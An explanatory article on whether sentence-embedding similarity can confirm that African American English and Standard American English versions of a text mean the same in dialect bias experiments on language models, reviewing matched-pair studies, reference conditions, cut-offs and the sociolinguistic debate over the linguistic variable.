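# Sentence embeddings as a control for meaning when comparing utterances across dialects

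## Why does a dialect bias experiment need to hold meaning fixed?

A dialect bias experiment tests whether a language model, a program trained to predict and produce text, treats people differently because of the dialect they write in. The experimenter gives the model two versions of a message, called a matched pair, and compares the responses. Most of this work compares African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak, with Standard American English (SAE), the variety taught in schools and used in most formal writing. A difference in the responses shows bias only if both versions mean the same thing. A procedure meant to ensure this is called a meaning control. A common one uses sentence embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a trained model produces from text. The researcher checks that the two versions have similar embeddings, usually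 with a score called cosine similarity.

A tweet in AAE begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its SAE counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, put each version into prompts that didn't mention race. One was an unfinished sentence about what a person who says this tends to be, and they measured how probable the model made "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word. Other prompts asked for the writer's occupation, or presented the tweet as a defendant's statement and asked for a verdict.

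### From two recordings to two tweets

The design is older than language models. In 1960 Wallace Lambert and three colleagues studied how people in Canada reacted to French and English. Soukup quotes their procedure in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*. They recorded four bilingual men reading a two-and-a-half-minute passage of philosophical French prose and a fluent English translation of it. They mixed in two other readers and told the listeners to expect ten different voices. The speaker and the content stayed the same, so if listeners rated a man's French recording differently from his English one, the language was the likely reason. Each recording is called a "guise", which gives the matched guise technique its name. *Judging Personality from Language Usage* recounts that researchers soon applied the technique to contrasting dialects and accents as well.

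Soukup doubts that the disguise was needed. Lambert's group offered no direct evidence that listeners failed to recognise the repeated voices, and recognition may not matter much. In a pilot in Oman, a man recognised his own aunt and still rated her as sounding much less educated in Baluchi, a minority language there, than in Arabic. An experiment may therefore work without the disguise, but it is harder to do without a fixed message, because listeners might then be reacting to what the speaker said.

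Moving the technique to text makes the message harder to fix. With recordings of two accents, the speaker can read exactly the same words. On a page, the dialect consists of the words, their order and their spelling, and these also carry the meaning. An experimenter cannot change one and be sure of having left the other alone. (Lambert's French and English passages had this problem too, but he had one passage to translate, not two thousand.)

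Hofmann and colleagues call their version matched guise probing. For each adjective they computed an association score over n pairs:

q = (1/n) Σ log [ P(adjective | AAE text) / P(adjective | SAE text) ]

A positive q means that the model associates the adjective more strongly with AAE. Any difference between the two texts in a pair, whether in grammar, punctuation or content, affects the ratio.

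The probe had two settings. The meaning-matched setting used 2,019 AAE tweets with SAE translations. The non-meaning-matched setting used 2,000 AAE and SAE tweets sampled from an older collection, where tweets strongly aligned with African Americans counted as AAE and those strongly aligned with white people counted as SAE. These tweets are independent texts. For example, one writer complains about a freezing house and another about having to leave her boyfriend to go to work.

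The main results pool both settings over twelve models, from GPT2 to GPT4, all now several generations old. The five adjectives most strongly associated with AAE were the same for GPT2, RoBERTa and T5: "dirty", "stupid", "rude", "ignorant" and "lazy". Three of these were also among the top five that American college students chose for African Americans in a 1933 study. The models associated AAE least with jobs that mostly require a degree, such as professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook and guard. In the mock trials, the conviction rate was 68.7% for AAE text and 62.1% for SAE text. When the prompt said the defendant had committed first-degree murder, the sentence was death rather than life in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for SAE.

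The preprint of the same work, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives the verdicts for each setting:

| Outcome and setting | AAE | SAE | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction, meaning matched | 67.6% | 59.1% | 8.5 |
| Conviction, meaning not matched | 70.9% | 68.2% | 2.7 |
| Death sentence, meaning matched | 27.3% | 24.3% | 3.0 |
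| Death sentence, meaning not matched | 28.4% | 19.9% | 8.5 |

AAE does worse in every row, a consistency that Hofmann and colleagues stress. But the conviction rate on SAE text is 59.1% in one collection and 68.2% in the other, a difference of 9.1 points with no change of dialect. The two collections differ in topic and also in polish, since one contains tidy translations and the other raw tweets. Such differences can evidently shift the conviction rate as much as dialect does, which is the practical reason to control for meaning.

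The two settings therefore measure different things. Unmatched tweets resemble what a hiring system would process if it screened applicants' social media posts, because people who write in different dialects also tend to write about different things. A gap in this setting may be a real harm to AAE speakers, but it cannot be attributed to dialect. Matched pairs remove topic from the comparison but, as Hofmann and colleagues acknowledge, may understate the harm. A gap between matched pairs could also come from a fault in the matching. The pooled conviction and death-sentence rates are about twice as close to the meaning-matched rates as to the unmatched rates, so the headline figures depend mostly on the matched pairs.

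### Where the 2,019 pairs come from

Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020) created the pairs for *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, a study of how GPT-2 continues AAE and SAE prompts. They drew tweets of at least 15 words from a collection that a statistical model had sorted using census data on where people tweeted, and kept only those to which the model assigned at least a 99.9% probability of alignment with AAE. They then paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rewrite each tweet in SAE. The workers had to be in the United States and have an approval rate above 97% on earlier tasks, neither of which tests knowledge of AAE.

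The instructions described SAE as the English of formal contexts such as professional communication. They told workers to change the vocabulary to SAE "while maintaining their intent", keep the clause structure and rough length, and punctuate properly. Workers also had to keep swear words, replace the n-word with an equivalent, remove emoticons, and expand or translate acronyms, so that "lol" might become "That's funny". They translated each tweet in two parts, with the last five words as the second part, because the GPT-2 experiment needed that split.

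Some of these rules change more than dialect. In the worked example, "hubby" becomes "husband", but "hubby" is casual English in many dialects, so the rule changes register (how language varies by situation rather than by speaker group). The SAE version also drops the sad face at the end of the original, which shows how the writer feels about going to bed alone.

Groenwold and colleagues call the result "intent-equivalent" but don't formally define the term. In practice, it means that workers were told to preserve intent and that a later check mostly confirmed they had. People who identified themselves as native AAE speakers or as code-switchers (people who move between dialects) judged whether the two phrases in each of 156 randomly chosen pairs were semantically equivalent. Native speakers accepted 90% of the pairs and code-switchers 95%. These rates are decent for crowd work, but across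 the whole set they would still leave between 100 and 200 unidentified pairs whose phrases differ in meaning.

The inference to bias depends on the label of equivalent intent. When Groenwold and colleagues ran a sentiment classifier on the last segments of the original tweets, it marked 57.7% of the AAE segments as negative and 49.9% of the SAE ones. They attributed the gap to a fault in the classifier because the intent was the same. The average of two other sentiment tools showed almost no difference, 19.7% against 20.3%. The first classifier may be biased against AAE, but it may also have picked up on something the rewriting removed, and we cannot tell which from the scores alone.

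### How a change of meaning can look like prejudice

For example, an AAE speaker might tweet "I be late to work", and a rewriter who does not know the dialect might turn it into "I am late to work". In AAE, "be" in this position marks a habit, so the tweet means that she is often late, while the SAE version means that she is late this time. If a model gives "unreliable" a probability of 0.30 after the first and 0.20 after the second, the log ratio is log(0.30/0.20), about 0.41. This is then averaged in as evidence of a link between AAE and unreliability, even though the difference in meaning could explain it.

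Yet a fair-minded reader fluent in both dialects would make the same distinction, since a person who is often late is less reliable than a person who is late today. Had the rewriter written "I am usually late to work", an unprejudiced model could have given 0.30 to both versions, for a log ratio of zero. In this pair, the experiment measured only meaning drift, an unintended difference in meaning that the rewriting introduced. Drift can also hide prejudice. If the rewriter makes the SAE version sound worse than the original, a model that penalises AAE may appear unbiased.

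Real pairs drift too. Among the five examples that Hofmann and colleagues print from the 2,019, one AAE writer is "finna go to sleep" and the SAE writer is "finally going to sleep". "Finna" marks the immediate future, roughly "about to", and says nothing about a long wait. It is hard to see that slip making anyone look lazy or guilty, but it does show that a worker could misread a common AAE word and the pair could stay in the dataset. (Whether any two sentences in different dialects match exactly is a harder question.)

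Drift in meaning is a poor explanation for the whole effect. Hofmann and colleagues also tested single features of AAE, measuring how much more strongly a model ties the 1933 stereotypes to AAE than it ties other adjectives. Changing "chatting" to "chattin", and other verbs in the same way, gave an average score of 0.049, reliably above zero, though such a spelling change can hardly alter a word's meaning. Habitual "be" scored 0.111, even with "usually" in the SAE version to preserve the habitual meaning. Adding random errors to the SAE tweets strengthened the stereotypes only about half as much as real AAE did. It is still uncertain how much of the gap in the tweet pairs comes from prejudice, and because "chattin" is casual as well as dialectal, register could explain some of its effect.

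### The pairs in 2026

In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets in all 2,019 Groenwold pairs on twelve traits, from 1 to 5. The models saw each tweet alone in one condition and both versions together in the other. When they saw tweets alone, they already rated the AAE versions worse on nearly every trait. The gap for articulation was 0.59 to 0.69 in Cohen's d, which is the average difference divided by its standard deviation. Most gaps widened when the models saw both versions together, and the average d for DeepSeek-V3 rose by about 52%.

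Kondapally and colleagues had expected this because they thought direct comparison makes subtle differences more salient. The same reasoning applies to differences in meaning. When a model is given "finna" next to "finally", the words differ in both dialect and meaning, so the design cannot show which difference the comparison amplified. The researchers' attempted remedy depends even more on the pairs matching in meaning. They trained a model to give each AAE tweet the score it had given the SAE version, reasoning that the same intent deserves the same score. Where the intent differs, that training teaches the model to overlook something the writer said.

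Other teams write their own pairs. Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) replicated the work of Hofmann and colleagues on a small scale, with 15 pairs and three models. Their paper, *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, was presented at a workshop of the software engineering conference FSE in July 2026. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to choose between software engineer and janitor, it picked software engineer for seven of the SAE sentences and one of the AAE sentences. Ullasci and colleagues call the pairs semantically matched and print all of them, so readers can judge. In one pair, "I am exhausted after working all day" corresponds to "I be tired as hell after workin all day". The AAE version adds a mild curse and describes a habitual state instead of a single day. In another pair, the SAE sentence contains "ain't". With only 15 pairs, a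 few like these can noticeably shift the totals, and Ullasci and colleagues describe their findings as exploratory.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) uses 35 constructed pairs, with AAE features applied from a documented list, and reports 144,402 responses from 19 models. It states that the propositional content, what each text asserts to be true, was identical across versions. The list lets readers see what changed, but it includes habitual "be", which keeps the content identical only where the SAE sentence already describes a habit.

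### What a sentence embedding is

Native speakers looked at 156 of the 2,019 pairs. Having them read every pair in every new dataset takes time and money, so an automatic score from sentence embeddings is attractive.

A program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It usually keeps common words whole but may split a rarer one, such as "finna", into two or three pieces. Each token starts with a list of numbers, called a vector. The encoder, a neural network, then passes these vectors through a series of layers, each of which adjusts every token's vector based on the others. As a result, "bank" has a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan".

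At this point each token has its own vector, so longer sentences have more vectors. Pooling combines a sentence's vectors into one, most often by averaging them. If a three-token sentence had the token vectors (1, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 4), its embedding would be their mean, (3, 4). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers instead of two, and no single number has an obvious meaning.

Learning to predict missing words does not by itself give an encoder useful sentence vectors, so developers train it further on pairs of texts that belong together: paraphrases, duplicate questions from web forums, captions of the same photograph. In a common method, the encoder processes a batch of such pairs at once. For each sentence aᵢ with partner bᵢ, training reduces the quantity

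−log [ exp(s(aᵢ, bᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(aᵢ, bⱼ)/τ) ]

Here s is the similarity of two embeddings, the sum runs over all the partners in the batch, and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the method separates them. The quantity shrinks when a sentence moves closer to its own partner and away from the other sentences' partners. After training on millions of pairs, the encoder places texts like those the developers paired close together. Similarity therefore depends on the training pairs, and an encoder trained without any pairs that match "finna" with "about to" was not directly taught to place them together.

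The usual choice for s is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator of the cosine is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. For u and w = (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0 and the vectors are at a right angle. Doubling u to (6, 8) changes neither cosine, because the cosine depends only on direction. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 1 means that the two embeddings point the same way.

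Researchers test whether such scores follow meaning by comparing them with human judgement on semantic textual similarity (STS) benchmarks. People rate pairs of sentences from 0 (different topics) to 5 (same meaning), with 4 for pairs that differ only in unimportant details. The widely used STS Benchmark, from 2017, has 8,628 pairs taken from news, image captions and online forums.

An encoder's score on the benchmark is the correlation between its cosines and the human ratings. This is usually a rank correlation, which measures only how closely the two orderings of the pairs agree. The correlation does not show what a cosine of 0.8 means. One encoder may give 0.8 to close paraphrases, and another to sentences that merely share a subject. The benchmark also covers the whole scale from 0 to 5, so much of an encoder's correlation can come from separating related sentences from unrelated ones.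 The two sentences in a matched pair are nearly always related, so an experimenter who wants to catch "finally" in place of "finna" needs an encoder that can distinguish a 4 from a 5.

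## How are sentence embeddings used to check that two dialect versions mean the same?

Suppose a researcher has 2,000 matched pairs and has run an encoder over them to get a cosine similarity for each pair. She can use these numbers in four ways, which support rather different claims.

The easiest check is to report the mean similarity score. A low mean can reveal a widespread error, such as a spreadsheet column that has slipped down a row, but a high mean can hide a minority of bad pairs. If 95% of the pairs score 0.93 and the other 100 score 0.73, the mean is 0.92, which looks healthy even though those 100 pairs may differ in meaning.

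A threshold filter discards every pair whose similarity score falls below a cut-off chosen by the researcher. This removes the minority of pairs that differ in meaning, provided that such differences lower the score and the cut-off is set correctly.

A researcher can also compare the similarity scores of the dialect pairs with those of reference conditions, which are texts whose relation to the original is already known, such as misspelled copies, translations, or texts about something else. A cosine of 0.92 is hard to interpret on its own, but easier once we know that the same encoder gives unrelated texts 0.41.

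Similarity can also serve as a covariate, a variable that an analysis adjusts for. If gapᵢ is the difference between a model's ratings of the two versions in pair i, and simᵢ is their similarity, a regression could fit

gapᵢ = a + b(1 − simᵢ) + errorᵢ

and take a as the gap that would remain between versions with a similarity of 1. This keeps every pair. But it amounts to a prediction about pairs that hardly exist, because two texts in different dialects almost never have identical embeddings. And if similarity falls because a text contains more AAE, with its meaning intact, the adjustment removes part of the bias that the experiment was meant to measure.

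### Damaged copies, translations and unrelated texts

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) studied at what stage of building a language model the disadvantage for dialect speakers arises. Yang began with a similarity check and made an unusually thorough comparison with reference conditions.

It covers two sets of pairs, the Groenwold tweets and pairs made with Multi-VALUE, a program that applies grammatical rules to turn SAE text into other dialects. Yang used its AAE, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean versions of text from a question-answering dataset. The encoder was EmbeddingGemma, a small open model from Google that represents each text with up to 768 numbers. Yang put a short prefix before every text to mark the task as sentence similarity, as Google recommends.

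For the references, Yang changed the form of the same SAE texts in ways that were supposed to preserve their meaning. The "swap" condition gave each character a 5% chance of being replaced with a different, random one. Other conditions inserted random characters at the same rate, deleted characters at a rate of 15%, or scrambled the capitalization. Yang also used Google Translate to translate the texts into French, Chinese, Hindi, Polish, Khmer and Yoruba.

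On the rule-made pairs, all five dialects scored above 0.98 (one caption in the appendix puts the bound at 0.97), while the altered copies ranged from 0.659 to 0.978. On the tweets the results were less tidy:

| Text compared with the SAE tweet | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Copy with characters replaced (5%) | 0.956 |
| Copy with characters inserted (5%) | 0.951 |
| AAE tweet | 0.92 |
| Copy with characters deleted (15%) | 0.840 |
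| Copies with scrambled capitals | 0.702 to 0.786 |
| Translations | 0.534 to 0.872 |
| Unrelated text | 0.41 |

Yang tested the ordering with a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, using 429 sentences for the rule-made pairs. For each sentence, the test subtracts the similarity score of a reference, such as the French version, from that of the dialect version. It then ranks these differences by size and compares the rank total of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. If neither version tended to score higher, the two totals would be about equal. After correcting for the number of comparisons, p was below 0.001 for every dialect against every reference. On the tweets, AAE also scored significantly higher than the deletions, the scrambled capitals and the translations.

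The ordering is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance. But the test only shows which of two texts the encoder places closer to the original. All 429 dialect versions could have changed the meaning a little, and p would be just as small as long as the French versions scored even lower.

### What the references leave out

Yang's stated aim is only to reduce the concern that "gross semantic mismatch" explains the gaps, and the check does that. The mean of 0.92 is well above 0.41, and it would have been far lower if the crowd workers had written about other subjects or someone had misaligned the file.

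Yang then draws a stronger conclusion from the high scores, that behaviour which depends on dialect reflects biases about surface form. That requires the absence of subtle drift as well, and none of the references bears on it. They are either copies that should keep the whole meaning or texts that share none of it. What is missing is a small meaning edit. Changing "I am late to work" to "I am early to work" reverses the message and leaves all but one word in place. If EmbeddingGemma gave that edit 0.70, a score of 0.92 for the AAE tweets would be quite reassuring. If it gave the edit 0.95, then 0.92 would be compatible with drift in any number of pairs. (Other researchers have built tests around such edits.)

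The order of the references also suggests that the score reflects more than preserved meaning. Writing a tweet LiKe ThIs doesn't change what it asserts, but lowers its score by more than 0.2. Deleting 15% of the characters makes some words unreadable, yet these damaged tweets score higher than some of the translations. Google's Khmer or Yoruba translations may be poor, but it is hard to believe that they preserve less of the meaning than the damaged tweets do. An AAE tweet that outranks these references therefore resembles its SAE version in the properties that affect EmbeddingGemma's embeddings, and meaning is only one of those properties.

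Two reference comparisons score higher than the dialect pairs. An 80-character tweet has about four wrong characters after the replacement treatment, yet it scores 0.956, against 0.92 for the real AAE tweet. The dialect pairs may score lower because the instructions made Groenwold's workers change far more than four characters, which is harmless, or because some workers misread the tweet. Both would lower the mean, and the mean doesn't distinguish between them. Misreading is less of a problem for the rule-made pairs, which needed a check least, because a program applies the same rule each time and leaves the rest of the sentence alone. This may be part of why they score so high.

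The check also stops short of some of the data that matter most. Yang measures accuracy on ReDial, a set of reasoning problems in SAE and AAE, where GPT-5.5 with step-by-step reasoning falls from 91.1% correct to 88.0%. The comparison with EmbeddingGemma covers the tweets and the Multi-VALUE texts and leaves ReDial out. That is unfortunate, because in a maths problem a slip in one quantity changes the right answer. (EmbeddingGemma also descends from Gemma 3, one of the model families that Yang audits, so the encoder is not fully independent of them.)

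### Does the score reward familiar text?

Yang tests whether the encoder gives high scores to text that is easy to predict, whatever its meaning. If so, the kinds of alteration that most raise perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, should have the lowest similarity. Yang computed how much each alteration raised perplexity per token relative to the SAE original, and correlated this with mean similarity across the alterations. The correlation was positive, 0.54 for the rule-made set and 0.43 for the tweets. Yang concludes from this that similarity tracks meaning rather than predictability.

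The translations probably produce much of that result. They score low on similarity, and several also have very low perplexity. The Khmer tweets have 0.05 times the perplexity of the SAE tweets, and the Hindi tweets 0.13 times. Tokenizers tend to split such scripts into many small pieces, and the next piece of a character is easy to predict from the first, so the low perplexity hardly shows that Khmer is easier to model than English. A few points that are low on both measures will raise a correlation whether or not the encoder favors familiar English.

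Among the misspelled tweets, which at least remain English, the pattern is reversed, and similarity falls as perplexity rises. Replacement multiplies perplexity by 2.33 and leaves similarity at 0.956. Insertion multiplies perplexity by 3.74 and leaves similarity at 0.951, while deletion multiplies it by 9.64 and leaves similarity at 0.840. This is what the objection predicts, but three conditions are weak evidence, and heavy deletion destroys meaning as well as predictability.

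Yang has better evidence in the rule-made set. The Singaporean versions there raise perplexity by a factor of 4.92, more than random insertions do (4.41), but still score above every damaged copy, so predictability alone cannot explain their higher scores.

Even so, the correlation compares kinds of alteration across a dozen or so conditions. It does not resolve the worry about matched pairs, which concerns individual pairs within one kind. An accurate SAE version of a "finna" tweet might score lower than an inaccurate one that reuses more of the tweet's familiar words. Testing this would require comparing the scores of AAE pairs that fluent speakers accept with the scores of those they reject.

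### When unrelated sentences score 0.81

Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, ran a similar control for American and British English. They wanted to show that language models predict American spellings more easily, and first checked that their sentence pairs were equivalent. They averaged the hidden states (the vectors a model computes for each token) from the ten models they were studying, rather than using a separate encoder.

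At the final layer, the mean cosine similarity was 0.989 for matched American and British sentences, 0.928 for American sentences with damaged characters, and 0.814 for unrelated sentences.

A cosine of 0.989 is higher than any on Yang's tweets, but unrelated sentences here already score 0.814. They score this high because the vectors share a large common part, whatever the sentences are about. Adding 10 to every number in the earlier example vectors u = (3, 4), v = (4, 3) and w = (4, −3) gives them such a common part. The cosine of u and v rises from 0.96 to 0.997, and that of u and w from 0 to 0.94. The scores are now close together near 1, although the relation between the sentences has not changed.

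One way to read such scores is to ask how far a pair has come from the floor towards 1:

(similarity − floor) / (1 − floor)

For the matched spellings this is 0.175/0.186, or 0.94, and for the damaged sentences it is 0.61. For Yang's tweets, which have a floor of 0.41, it is 0.86. The difference between 0.989 and 0.928, small as it looks, therefore covers a third of the usable range. Drift that would lower a cosine by 0.05 in Yang's setting might lower it by only about 0.016 here, which a reader would probably overlook. In the middle layers of the same models, the three figures are 1.000, 0.999 and 0.997, which are too close together to use for checking by eye.

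The rescaled figure favours the matched sentences, as expected, since few people doubt that "color" and "colour" mean the same. But the full sentences can still differ in meaning. Nayeem and Rafiei placed each spelling in a template, and the templates for this control include "The word is" and "The article used the spelling", followed by the word. An article that used the spelling "color" did not necessarily use "colour", so one sentence can be true when the other is false. They count such pairs as equivalent, and hidden-state similarity averages 0.989 across the whole set. They probably chose the templates to keep everything but the spelling constant, which is reasonable for measuring prediction. As a test of meaning, however, the control includes pairs that make different claims, and the high average does not reveal this.

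### Checking captions by the pictures they produce

For text-to-image systems, researchers can also check meaning by comparing the generated images. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, audited the filters meant to stop these systems from producing harmful images. They started from 4,616 SAE prompts, about half of them harmful, and had GPT-5.4 rewrite each in five dialects.

Their text-level check used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. They compared each dialect prompt with its SAE original. As a reference, they used pairs of different SAE prompts from the same category, such as two prompts about food, which is a more demanding comparison than unrelated text. On the harmful prompts, the dialect versions scored from 0.70 (Jamaican English) to 0.97 (Indian English), with AAE at 0.81 and the reference at 0.41. On the harmless prompts, the margins over the reference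 are much smaller. One filter, NSFW-T, wrongly flagged 15.58% of the harmless SAE prompts, and the last column below shows how that rate changed for the dialect versions.

| Harmless prompts | Text similarity | Image similarity | Change in false alarms (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different SAE prompts, same category | 0.56 | 0.65 | |
| AAE | 0.69 | 0.89 | +16.79 |
| Chicano English | 0.61 | 0.88 | +28.17 |
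| Singaporean English | 0.74 | 0.90 | +5.71 |
| Indian English | 0.75 | 0.91 | +0.12 |
| Jamaican English | 0.67 | 0.86 | −7.54 |

Kim and colleagues call the text similarities a supporting signal that the rewrites kept their meaning, since all of them exceed the reference. The support is weak for Chicano English, whose similarity of 0.61 is only about a ninth of the way from the reference to 1. In CLIP's embedding space, a Chicano English rewrite of a food prompt is therefore barely closer to its original than a different food prompt is. Chicano English also has the largest rise in false alarms, while Indian English has the highest similarity and almost no change in false alarms. Jamaican English does not fit this pattern, and five dialects are too few to establish one, but it is still a reason to be cautious about the large rise for Chicano English. Such a pattern could arise because the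 rewrites drifted in meaning, or because the filter and the encoder both react to the same unfamiliar spellings.

The authors also had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate every dialect prompt back into SAE, and compared the result with the original. Because both texts are then in SAE, dialect bias in the scoring tools can't directly affect the comparison. A model trained to judge whether two texts have the same content accepted 98.46% of the pairs, rejected 0.065%, and gave inconsistent answers on the rest. Harmless Chicano prompts again had the lowest acceptance rate, at 93.2%. OpenAI's moderation tool gave the same verdict on the original and the back-translation in 98.9% of cases.

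This is stronger evidence than the CLIP scores. Kim and colleagues call it a conservative estimate of rewriting quality, reasoning that two translations accumulate more errors than one. But the second translation can also undo an error made in the first. If GPT-5.4 turned "I am late" into "I be late", and Gemini turned that back into "I am late", the round trip would look perfect, even though the AAE version means that the speaker is habitually late.

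The image check used CLIP to compare the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator, produced from the two versions of each prompt with its safety guardrails off. Harmless pairs scored between 0.86 and 0.91, well above the 0.65 for pictures of different prompts in the same category. Harmful pairs scored lower: 0.72 for Jamaican English, 0.80 for AAE, 0.83 for both Chicano and Singaporean English, and 0.89 for Indian English. The corresponding reference score was 0.58.

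The pictures suggest that the rewrites, including the Chicano ones, usually kept the main subject. But the comparison makes the rewrites look somewhat closer in meaning than they are, because the generator started both pictures in a pair from the same random noise, which tends to produce similar layouts, while the reference pictures started from different noise. It would also be difficult to draw the distinctions that matter here, such as the difference between being late and being habitually late.

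Kim and colleagues attribute the low values to the generator's trouble with unfamiliar words, but they concede that they cannot separate this from leftover drift in meaning and that the image similarities alone don't establish their interpretation. The same problem affects the text similarities, because the cosine can fall either when CLIP handles a word badly or when the word means something else.

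### Typos with the same similarity

Kim and colleagues also use similarity almost as a covariate, but they adjust for it through the experimental design rather than a regression. For each dialect prompt, they added random typos to the SAE original until the CLIP similarity between the damaged copy and the original was about the same as that between the dialect version and the original. A search procedure adjusted the typo rate until the two similarities were within 0.005 of each other or it ran out of attempts. If the filter's output depended only on distance from the original, typos and dialect should have had the same effect.

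Chicano English raised NSFW-T's false alarms by 28.17 points, while the matching typos lowered them by 0.12. African American English (AAE) raised them by 16.79 points, and its matching typos raised them by 0.03. This is good evidence that the filter responds to something more specific than odd-looking text.

It is harder to tell whether dialect is what raises the filter's score. One harmless prompt describes a boy on a skateboard doing a "dynamic jump trick". In the AAE version he is "doing a sick jump trick and stuff", and the score rises from 0.05 to 0.92. The version with typos is about as similar to the original (0.75, against 0.76 for the AAE version) but scores only 0.04. However, "sick" is slang in many dialects, "and stuff" is casual in most of them, and neither was in the original. In a harmful prompt, a thief "moves" through an alley, "taking" a toolbox. In the AAE version, he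 "creep" through it, "snatchin'" the toolbox. The missing -s on "creep" is AAE grammar, but the verbs are also more sinister, which is not a feature of the dialect. A filter meant to detect crime might reasonably score them higher, as this one does (0.93 against 0.56).

Random typos will almost never replace a neutral verb with a sinister one, so matching the typos to the dialect version equalises how far the embedding moved but does not show what moved it. A regression that adjusted for similarity would have the same weakness.

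### Where to put the cut-off

Cosine similarity has no natural cut-off, so researchers who want to filter by it usually calibrate one against human judgements. Kim and colleagues used no filter. They dropped the word-overlap filter that an earlier dialect benchmark had used, to keep the natural spread of dialect texts.

One way to choose a cut-off is to use the STS Benchmark. A researcher can run her encoder over its rated pairs and look for the cosine above which nearly all pairs have a human rating of at least 4. This has the advantage of tying the cut-off to the encoder she is using. But the raters rarely had to decide whether habitual "be" is one of the unimportant details that can differ in a pair rated 4. She could require a rating close to 5 instead, but the cut-off would then discard more pairs. Because the benchmark wasn't designed around matched dialect pairs, she couldn't use it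 to estimate how many faithful AAE versions would be among those discarded.

A loose standard is enough for some purposes. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković et al., 2025) simulated a technology forum with language models as users, and used embedding similarity to compare its topics with those of the real forum. The topics matched almost completely, but the simulated opening posts were much more toxic than the real ones. That difference doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what people are discussing, but in a bias experiment a difference in tone between the two dialect versions would ruin the comparison.

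The other source of human judgements is a set of paraphrases annotated for the purpose. Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) used one in *SPARTA*, which studies image models rather than dialect. They generated rewordings of questions about pictures to find ones that kept the meaning but confused the model, and needed an automatic way to discard those that changed the question. They labelled 310 pairs by hand as valid or invalid paraphrases. Using the encoder Qwen3-Embedding-8B, they then tried cut-offs from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, found that 0.8 worked best, and tried four more values around it.

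Zinkovich and colleagues compared cut-offs by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are valid) with recall (the share of valid pairs that the procedure accepts). Cut-offs of 0.8 and 0.825 tied with an F1 score of 0.749. The team chose 0.825 because its precision was slightly higher, at 0.671 against 0.655.

A precision of 0.671 means that about a third of the accepted pairs were not valid paraphrases. The cut-off was applied after a language model had judged every pair and a pattern-matching rule had removed those with changed capitals or final punctuation. The language model alone had a precision of 0.530. Adding the rule and the cut-off raised this to 0.671 but lowered recall from 0.946 to 0.847. The cut-off was also chosen and tested on the same 310 pairs, which tends to make the result look better than it would on new ones. But the sample had been filled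 with hard cases, and an ordinary set of paraphrases would contain fewer bad ones.

Their definition of a valid paraphrase would need changes to work for dialect. It required correct grammar, and an annotator used to SAE might mark a grammatical AAE sentence as ungrammatical. The rule about capitals and punctuation would also reject a large share of the Groenwold pairs, because their SAE versions had to be properly punctuated.

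The 0.825 cut-off would not transfer to other encoders either. With Yang's encoder, it would accept the average tweet with 15% of its characters deleted. With CLIP, it would reject the average harmless prompt in all five of Kim's dialects. In the final layer of the models that Nayeem and Rafiei used, the average pair of unrelated sentences would score only 0.011 below it.

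## Can sentences in two dialects have the same meaning?

Choosing a cut-off makes sense only if some pairs mean the same thing. Sociolinguists, who study how language varies between groups of speakers, have argued since the 1970s about whether two versions of a sentence can mean the same thing when they differ in more than pronunciation.

### From "shoppin'" to the liquor closet

William Labov, a linguist who did much to make the study of variation quantitative, defined the linguistic variable as "alternate ways of saying 'the same' thing" (quoted in Christensen and Jensen, *Analysing and Explaining Syntactic Variation*). "Shopping" and "shoppin'", for example, are two variants of one variable. To compare social groups, a linguist counts every place where a speaker could have used either form and works out the share of "shoppin'" in each group. If the forms differed in meaning, a gap between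 the groups might show only that they had different things to say. A bias experiment relies on the same reasoning, but it studies how a model judges the forms rather than how people produce them.

The assumption is safe for "shoppin'", because the last consonant has no meaning of its own. Lavandera (1978), in *Where does the sociolinguistic variable stop?*, objected that words and grammatical constructions have meanings by definition, so a speaker who swaps one for another may also change the message. Romaine (1981), in *On the Problem of Syntactic Variation*, went further, calling the hope of extending Labov's method to syntax premature and the idea itself incoherent, since no existing theory was developed enough to deal with syntactic variation. She thought the most serious issue was which theory of meaning, including meaning in use, sociolinguistics should be based on.

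In 1983, Weiner and Labov defended the method with a study of the English passive, which Tagliamonte recounts in *The Linguistic Variable* (2025). They treated "They broke into the liquor closet" and "The liquor closet was broken into" as variants of one variable because both describe the same event. To do this, they restricted "meaning" to which state of affairs a sentence describes and set aside anything else a listener might infer.

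That restriction leaves a lot out. Christensen and Jensen explain that the active construction presents its subject as the one who acts and the passive as the thing acted on, so the two differ in meaning even when they describe the same event. The example also depends on a vague "they". If the speaker says "We broke into the liquor closet" instead, the sentence is a confession, whereas the passive version only reports the break-in.

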